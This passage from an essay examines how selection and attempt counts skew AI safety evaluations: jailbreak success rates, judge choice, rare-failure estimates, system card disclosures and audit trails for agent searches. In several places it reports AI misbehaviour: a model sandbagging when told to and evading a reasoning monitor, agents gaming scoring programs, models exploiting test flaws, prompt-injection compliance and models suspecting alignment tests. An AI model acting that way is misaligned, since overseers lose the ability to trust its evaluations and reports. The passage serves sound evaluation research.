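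Many attack success rates combine existence and rate claims. The tester makes up to K attempts at each request, counts the request as a success if any attempt works, and reports the share of successes. If the attempts are independent and each works with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success is about 60 percent after 90 attempts and 98 percent after 400. The attack and the model are the same in both cases, so the success rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

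### The best of 36 settings

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on its settings. They tested two families of attack on 100 harmful requests, using small, openly available models. The last column of the table gives the share of requests on which at least one setting worked.

| Attack and model | Settings | Best setting (%) | Average setting (%) | Any setting (%) |
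|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81 | 15.9 | 100 |
| First attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52 | 7.1 | 85 |
| First attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17 | 2.7 | 43 |
| Second attack, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69 | 39.7 | 88 |
| Second attack, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75 | 51.6 | 93 |

In the first row, the best setting's rate is about five times the average, and very little of that gap is selection luck. If all 36 settings had a true rate of 15.9 percent and independent errors, the highest measured rate would average only about 24 percent. The runner-up scored 80 percent and the next setting 70, so luck probably added no more than about 2 points to the winner's 81.

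The average depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. Six of the 36 settings shared one parameter value and averaged 66 percent, while the other 30 averaged 6 percent. If Maple and colleagues had tested only those six, the best setting would have been 1.2 times the average instead of five times. An attacker who can see the results would soon abandon the other 30, so the average of all 36 is a poor guide to what they would achieve.

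Maple and colleagues discuss the objection that the best rate is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that the best rate is useful, but want researchers to publish the other two figures too. An attack that reaches 80 percent at best and averages 16 percent poses a different threat from one that reaches 50 percent and averages 40 percent.

The best setting's success rate can also understate the danger. On Llama-3.1-8B, that setting worked on 17 percent of requests, but an attacker who tried all 36 settings would succeed on 43 percent. Some of those successes could be errors by the automated judge, the program that decides whether a response is harmful. If the judge wrongly counted 1 percent of failed responses as successes, 36 attempts would produce at least one false success on about 30 percent of requests. Such errors probably aren't the main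 explanation, because 24 of the settings produced no recorded successes in 2,400 attempts, but the judge may make more errors on the kinds of responses that the other settings produce.

### How the judge and the number of attempts change the result

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the response was. One attack had a success rate of 96.0 percent with the first judge, 62.7 percent with the second and 2.7 percent with the third. It ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with the third.

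Reading the responses helped explain the difference. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected responses restated the request without answering it. They contained no refusal phrase but gave an attacker nothing useful. A researcher who chose the judge after seeing these results could present the same attack as the strongest or the weakest of the eight.

Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. On one model, an attack allowed up to 25 responses succeeded on 64 percent of requests, while another allowed only one succeeded on 32 percent. With a limit of five responses each, the first succeeded on 16 percent and the second on 66 percent. The first attack also went from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance.

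They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one attempt per request, no judge recorded a success. With 100 attempts per request, the language-model judge recorded at least one success for 50 percent of the requests. Both results would be consistent with each response having a 0.7 percent chance of being harmful. At that rate, about half of the requests would produce a harmful response within 100 attempts, but a single pass through all 50 would produce none 71 percent of the time.

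A judge that wrongly accepted 0.7 percent of harmless responses would produce the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues therefore checked responses by hand and estimated a success rate of about 42 percent. The review was informal and subjective, but it suggests most of the successes were real.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, describe further sources of noise. Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. They also ran one attack on one model with five reasonable software configurations, and its success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent. Some of that range may be noise, since chance alone would produce a range of about 10 points if each configuration had faced its own 100 requests.

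These choices give researchers another chance to select. Someone promoting the attack has a reason to prefer the version that gives 85 percent, while someone defending the model has a reason to prefer the one that gives 71. The choice of judge can also favour one side. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million responses and found differences of up to 25 percent for particular attacks and 24 percent between models.

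They also argue for small, imperfect tests. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. Machine learning has also made progress despite flawed measures. These are good reasons to use small tests to discover that an attack works, but they are less convincing when a developer claims that a mitigation lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points.

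### Auditing agents and very rare failures

To find out whether a model ever deceives users, it makes sense to have an automated auditor such as Petri produce thousands of transcripts and to read the worst one. A reader can confirm that the deception happened, no matter how many transcripts the auditor produced.

The score of the worst transcript is less reliable. Suppose 1,000 transcripts are equally mild and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. The worst-scoring one will look about 3.2 points worse than it is. A longer search also tends to find a worse transcript, so comparing two models by their worst cases is fair only if the auditor searched equally hard on both.

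The average score from an audit measures behaviour in the auditor's scenarios, which may be very unlike ordinary use. OpenAI repeatedly revised one test to provoke agents into following improper instructions on a message board. Sol followed them in 52 percent of samples and Astra in none. Sol can behave this way, but 52 percent is not an estimate of how often it would do so in normal work. If the designers used Sol's responses to guide their revisions, this would also bias the comparison in Astra's favour.

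Some failures are too rare to appear in a test at all. A tester can score how close each response came to failing and extrapolate from the highest scores. Suppose the tester has 1,000 responses and uses the top ten. If high scores become exponentially rarer, the estimate is

failure rate = (10/1,000) × exp(−(T − x)/b)

Here T is the score that counts as a failure, x is the eleventh-highest score, and b is the average amount by which the top ten exceed x. Using the highest scores is reasonable because the question is about extremes, but b depends on only ten responses, and the exponential magnifies any error in b. If the true failure rate is one in a million, about a third of such estimates will be above one in 110,000 or below one in 60 million.

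Selecting among these estimates can therefore be very misleading. If a developer tests twenty equally good mitigations, each on its own 1,000 responses, the lowest estimated failure rate will typically be thousands of times too low. Scoring noise tends to have the opposite effect. It adds high scores, so the estimate for a single mitigation will usually be too high.

### What recent system cards disclose

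A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. In their September 2026 cards, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose some of their choices about elicitation, attempts and model versions.

OpenAI says it tried several elicitation methods, including different prompts and scaffolds, and calls its capability results a "lower bound". Because safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also gives scores that count refusals as correct. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raises Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent, past the expert benchmark of 80 percent. The adjusted score probably overstates Astra's ability, since the model would have got some of the questions it refused wrong. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and treats Astra as having high biological capability.

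On one protein-prediction test, OpenAI ran two versions of the model, which scored 0.40 and 0.35, and reported the higher score in its table. Picking the higher of two scores adds little upward bias, and both scores were well below the warning level of 0.60 that OpenAI had set.

OpenAI also reports attack success by number of attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for Sol. For Astra, that could mean an average success rate per attempt of about 0.6 percent if all scenarios are equally hard, or 8.5 percent if attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the others. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for one and ten attempts, which helps distinguish these cases.

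Anthropic tested several snapshots of its model during training and says that results come from the final one unless noted otherwise. For some biology tests, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. The card is slightly inconsistent, because an introductory passage says that all the evaluations in the risk section used the final snapshot, while a later passage says that several scores came from the earlier version.

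On two of these biology tests, Anthropic reports the average over all trials with a 95 percent interval, so the scores aren't inflated by picking the best run. It also discloses that a software update changed the scores on one of them, a virology test, and reversed the models' order. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old software and 0.59 with the new, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and then 0.55. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful. Both models far exceeded the expert average of 0.22 with either version.

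### Do companies try hard enough to find dangerous abilities?

Critics have argued that AI companies put too little effort into elicitation and therefore underestimate what their models can do. In one example from 2025 or earlier, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR, an independent evaluator, had obtained 0.51 from the same model. In another, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent.

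These gaps are much larger than the likely inflation from trying too many methods. If an evaluator tries twenty equally good elicitation methods on 100 tasks each, luck adds at most about 9 points to the best score. For dangerous capabilities, a poor search therefore seems a bigger problem than the winner's curse, although 9 points could matter when a score is near a threshold.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it allowing several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more realistic when a user can easily recognise the best answer, such as a program that passes its tests. It may be too high for a laboratory protocol, because a user might need weeks of experiments to find out which of ten versions works.

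The companies have partial replies. Anthropic noted that its scores on the research tasks were not directly comparable with METR's. OpenAI concedes with the phrase "lower bound" that better elicitation could reveal more. Its refusal-adjusted scores and both companies' helpful-only models address one cause of underestimation. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations for a GPT-5 setting that uses extra computing power in parallel, because it considered the standard setting's results "strong proxies". That may be true, but a reader can't confirm it without at least some results from the stronger setting.

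More attempts may not help if a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying it checked 1,000 randomly selected transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. thezvi doubts that evaluators can keep relying on models' visible reasoning to detect sandbagging.

OpenAI's results support that concern. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions Astra had deliberately answered wrong. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when instructed to, but not that it does so on its own.

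## Which corrections carry over to safety evaluation reports

A correction that works for twenty specifications and 1,000 commuters may not work for twenty mitigations. Safety tests often have only a few hundred items, and each run can be expensive. Test items can leak into a model's training data, attackers respond to new mitigations, and a newer model may replace the tested one within months. Readers of a safety report may also not know how many mitigations the developer tried.

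### Twenty equally good mitigations

Suppose a developer tests twenty mitigations on 200 harmful requests each, and the model's true failure rate is 10 percent with every mitigation. The formula for equally good candidates predicts that the lowest measured failure rate will average about 6.0 percent. An exact binomial calculation gives 6.2 percent.

A typical winner has 12 failures, or 6 percent. The developer wants to report an upper bound that will be below the true rate no more than 5 percent of the time. The usual quick formula adds 1.645 standard errors:

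6 + 1.645 × 1.68 = 8.8 percent

This is below the true rate. A Bonferroni correction for twenty tries replaces 1.645 with 2.81, which raises the bound to 10.7 percent.

The quick formula is unreliable for failure rates this low. The exact method finds the failure rate at which 12 or fewer failures would occur only 5 percent of the time, or 0.25 percent after the correction. It gives a plain bound of 9.5 percent and an adjusted bound of 12.3 percent. Across repeated searches, the quick plain bound would be below the true failure rate 86 percent of the time and the quick adjusted bound 15 percent of the time, three times the intended 5 percent.

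The errors will be correlated if all the mitigations are tested on the same requests. If half of the requests give the same result under every mitigation and the results on the other half are independent, the correlation between any two mitigations' scores is 0.5. The table uses exact bounds.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average measured failure rate | 6.2% | 7.4% |
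| How often the plain bound is below the true rate | 48% | 24% |
| How often the adjusted bound is below the true rate | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Winner's average failure rate on 200 fresh requests | 10% | 10% |

Correlation halves the plain bound's error rate but still leaves it far above 5 percent. The adjusted bound works with or without correlation, but a report that uses it may still give 6 percent as its main estimate. The fresh test corrects the estimate as well. It would typically find 20 failures, with an exact upper bound of about 14 percent.

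Shrinkage would also move the estimate in the right direction. If the errors are independent and the variance of the twenty scores is about what noise alone would produce, shrinkage raises the winner's 6 percent to the average of 10. But twenty scores give only a rough measure of that variance. If it happened to be a third higher, the formula would treat a quarter of the winner's lead as real and give an estimate of 9 percent.

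### When each correction transfers

| Correction | When it transfers | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | In most tests, even if nobody counted the tries | Enough unseen items, used once | Leaked items, or attackers who change tactics |
| Multiplicity adjustment | When the list of candidates is fixed and no items are left over | An honest count and exact bounds | Unrecorded tries, or candidates built from earlier scores |
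| Shrinkage | When there are many similar candidates with noisy scores | The scores of all candidates | Few candidates, or one very unlike the rest |
| Replay | When an AI agent made the choice and reruns are cheap | The same agent version and prompt, and hundreds of reruns | Choices made by people, very small tests, or candidates that need training |
| Full disclosure of the search | Always | Automatic logging from the start | It corrects nothing by itself |

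Adjusting for multiplicity may require fewer extra tests than it seems when failures are rare. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, a mitigation chosen in advance has to handle 299 random requests without a failure. The best of twenty mitigations would need 597, and the best of a thousand would need 986. A developer who is unsure how many mitigations were tried can therefore use a high estimate. Undercounting is riskier. If the developer in the example had tried 100 mitigations but adjusted for only twenty, the winner's bound would be below the true rate 13 percent of the time.

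Replay transfers least well. Its subsamples, often a tenth of the data, would contain only 20 of the 200 requests. A mitigation with a true failure rate of 10 percent would have no failures on 12 percent of such subsamples, so the agent would be choosing from very different evidence. Replay also takes a lot of computation when each candidate is a newly trained model. Repeating a search of 150 training methods 240 times would take 36,000 training runs. Replay is better suited to choices that need less computation, such as which of many comparisons an agent highlights after the tests are complete. Even then, the developer has to keep access to the same version of the agent.

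Frequent model releases also use up held-out items. If each release influences the next, a test set that was fresh for one model is part of the selection set for its successor. A developer with 1,000 unseen requests could use 200 per release, enough for five releases. Shrinking a new model's score toward older models' scores is a poor substitute for fresh items, because it assumes that the models behave alike.

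None of these methods corrects for an attacker who adapts. Testing on fresh requests from the same source shows how well the mitigation handles attacks like those the developer already had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a stronger test. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, using a coding agent to build a program that applied one bypass pattern throughout each conversation. It worked across the malicious requests they had been given. A held-out test of a safeguard should include attackers who can study the safeguard and who played no part in choosing it.

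### An audit trail for an agent's search

Shin designed the growth-forecasting experiment to leave a complete record of an agent's search. Shin adapted the procedure from autoresearch, an open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and published the first version in March 2026.

1. The researcher writes an instruction file with the goal, the rules and a limit on the number of experiments.
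2. The researcher fixes the data and the scoring program. The agent may edit only one other program, which contains the method it is trying to improve.
3. The agent edits that program, and the scoring program tests it on the search data.
4. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the best earlier version.
5. The log records every attempt as kept, discarded or crashed, and the agent reads it before the next attempt.
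6. After the search ends, the researcher scores the final program once on data that the agent never had.

The researcher can check mechanically that the agent edited only the permitted file, and can rerun any logged attempt because the system saves every version.

The task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. Equal weights are hard to beat because estimating better ones adds noise. Shin asked the agent to find a rule for tuning peLASSO, a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest toward equality. The search data covered 65 forecast dates from 2000 to 2016. Shin assembled the held-out data, 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, only after the search ended.

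The table gives each method's typical forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The last row shows an earlier study's method, which averages the best group of up to six forecasters.

| Method | Search data | Held-out data | Held-out data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (232 experiments) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 (228 experiments) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
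| Run 3 (201 experiments) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best group of up to six | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |

Run 3 ranked ahead of Run 1 on the search scores but behind it on the held-out scores. Run 2's lead over the simple average shrank from 49 to 19 percent. Selection luck is a likely cause, but the economy also changed, most obviously in 2020, during the pandemic.

The held-out test is too small to settle which methods work. The one-sided p-values for beating the simple average were 0.18 for Run 1 and 0.13 for Run 2. Run 3's was 0.85, so its poor result could also be due to chance.

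Conflicting instructions partly explain why the agent strayed from tuning peLASSO. The instructions ruled out combining it with other methods but also suggested "combining previous near-misses" if progress stalled. According to the log, run 2, for example, ended by ranking the forecasters and correcting their biases. The limit on which file the agent could edit was easy to enforce, but the limit on which methods it could try depended on how it interpreted the instructions.

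The agent may also have known something about the held-out period. Shin kept that period's figures out of the agent's files, but a language model can remember economic history from its training. Shin therefore treats the held-out result as a guardrail, not as proof.

### The same record for a safety evaluation

A developer could use the same procedure when an agent searches for a mitigation.

| Part of the record | Forecasting search | Search for a mitigation |
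|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Find a tuning rule in about 200 experiments | The failure to reduce, the number of tries allowed, and the harmless requests the model must still answer |
| What the agent may change | One program | The system prompt, a safety filter or the training data |
| Fixed scoring | Past forecasts and an error formula | The requests, attacks, attempts per request and judge, with the version of each |
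| Log | Every program, its score and its status | Every mitigation and its result on every request, including crashes |
| Held-out test | 36 later quarters, scored once | New requests, and attackers who had no part in the search |

In a search for a dangerous capability, the agent would change the scaffold or the attack instead, and the rest of the record would stay the same.

Results for each request are more useful than one score per mitigation because a reader can use them to calculate how strongly the mitigations' errors are correlated, run a reality check or estimate how much shrinkage to apply. The scoring program should run where the agent can't change it, since some agents in Anthropic's automated research tried to game their scores.

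The record also has to include searches the developer discarded. Shin, for example, reported all three runs. If a developer ran five complete searches and published only the log of the best one, that log could be accurate and still omit most of the selection. Registering each search before it starts would make a missing log easier to notice.

### What current guidance covers

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16 percent reported any statistics. Recent guidance would improve on this, but it covers selection unevenly.

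OpenAI advises outside evaluators to start with the claim they want to support, whether it is about the most a model can do, how models compare or how well a safeguard works. It asks them to report the number of attempts and retries, the computing budget and the elicitation methods, and to call the score a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the improvement had not levelled off.

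For comparisons between models, OpenAI recommends choosing the scaffolds in advance, which limits selection. But it doesn't ask evaluators to list the scaffolds they tried and dropped, or to choose a scaffold on one set of tasks and report results on another. Its list of hazards includes contamination, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance and shortcuts that exploit the scoring, but not selection luck.

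The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft encourages evaluators to document their settings, consider publishing results for each item and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. It also reports that the draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis may leave out variation caused by the wording of prompts.

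The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats repeated runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They ran each task five times and found that the same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on another, so they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. This would also help with selection, provided evaluators report every run, because otherwise they have five chances to get a good result and report only that one.

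*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest advice on selection. It builds on the NIST draft and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to keep tuning data separate from reporting data, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also says they should record every setting they tried or discarded and explain their final choice. It describes preregistration as best practice.

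The International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. It notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages. With 200 items, this split could leave 50 for the final test. If 5 of those 50 were failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate would be about 20 percent, which is too imprecise for most safety claims. Evaluators should probably decide how precise the final test has to be before they allocate any items to tuning.

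This guidance does not cover the tests where developers choose among mitigations. The International Network leaves out safeguard testing and measures of a model's tendency to misbehave. OpenAI's playbook covers safeguards but not the tendency to misbehave. Neither tells evaluators to widen their intervals to account for the number of candidates tried.

The European Union's code of practice has a safety chapter that is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to evaluations with "internal validity", meaning the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. The definition gives examples of how to show this, including large samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs with different prompts and mitigations. It mentions separating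 training data from test data, but not separating the data used to choose a mitigation from the data used to report on it. It also doesn't mention the number of mitigations tried.

Other provisions could still reveal the search. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and mitigations for at least ten years, provide them to the EU's AI Office on request, and keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. An official who asked how a company chose its mitigation might learn about the rejected ones, but the code requires companies to publish only summaries. The code also requires elicitation at least as strong as that of likely attackers and tests of safeguards under attack, which guard against searching too little but not against selection luck.

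### Objections to reporting the search

A fresh test of the winner requires relatively few extra evaluations, which matters because developers may object to the expense. In the example, it adds 200 evaluations to a search of 4,000, or 5 percent. Hu and Tang recommend that studies of self-improving models always report a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection.

The objection is stronger when the search was small. A company that compares three mitigations using expert attackers can't cheaply hire a new team to test the winner. A multiplicity adjustment is a reasonable substitute for that new test. With 12 failures in 200 requests, adjusting for three tries raises the exact upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 9.5 to only 10.6 percent. But the adjustment doesn't make a small test precise. A developer would need about 1,600 requests to have an 80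 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10 to 8 percent, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the results with and without the mitigation.

A developer can publish the number of mitigations tried, their scores and the selection rule without publishing the test items, which can end up in training data or help attackers once public. An outside evaluator can hold the test items and check the full log. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* supports this arrangement by barring companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

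NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests models on data their developers never see. The people who provide the data learn how leading models perform, and the developers learn how their models compare. The programme's first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet show that the approach works for secret collections of attacks. Readers also have to trust the organisation that holds the data.

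The most serious objection is that a carefully adjusted interval can make a weak test look rigorous. The interval allows for chance in which requests the developer drew, but not for a biased judge. If the judge misses a fifth of all harmful answers, a true failure rate of 10 percent will look like 8 percent, however many fresh requests the developer tests. Generalised linear mixed models, which NIST found often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, can't correct an AI judge's wrong labels either.

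Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a sample of answers that people have also graded and then corrects the result for it. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. A safety test will usually need many more, because at a failure rate of 10 percent, 15 random answers would contain only one or two failures.

Reading the transcripts can change a result far more than any correction for selection. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI model becomes unlikely to complete it. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

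Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The evaluator Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, and the model still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI, Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52 percent of those samples, and in none from the control condition. A larger sample would narrow the interval around the test result, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A safety report should therefore state next to the interval which requests and attackers it covers, and report the results of these other checks separately.
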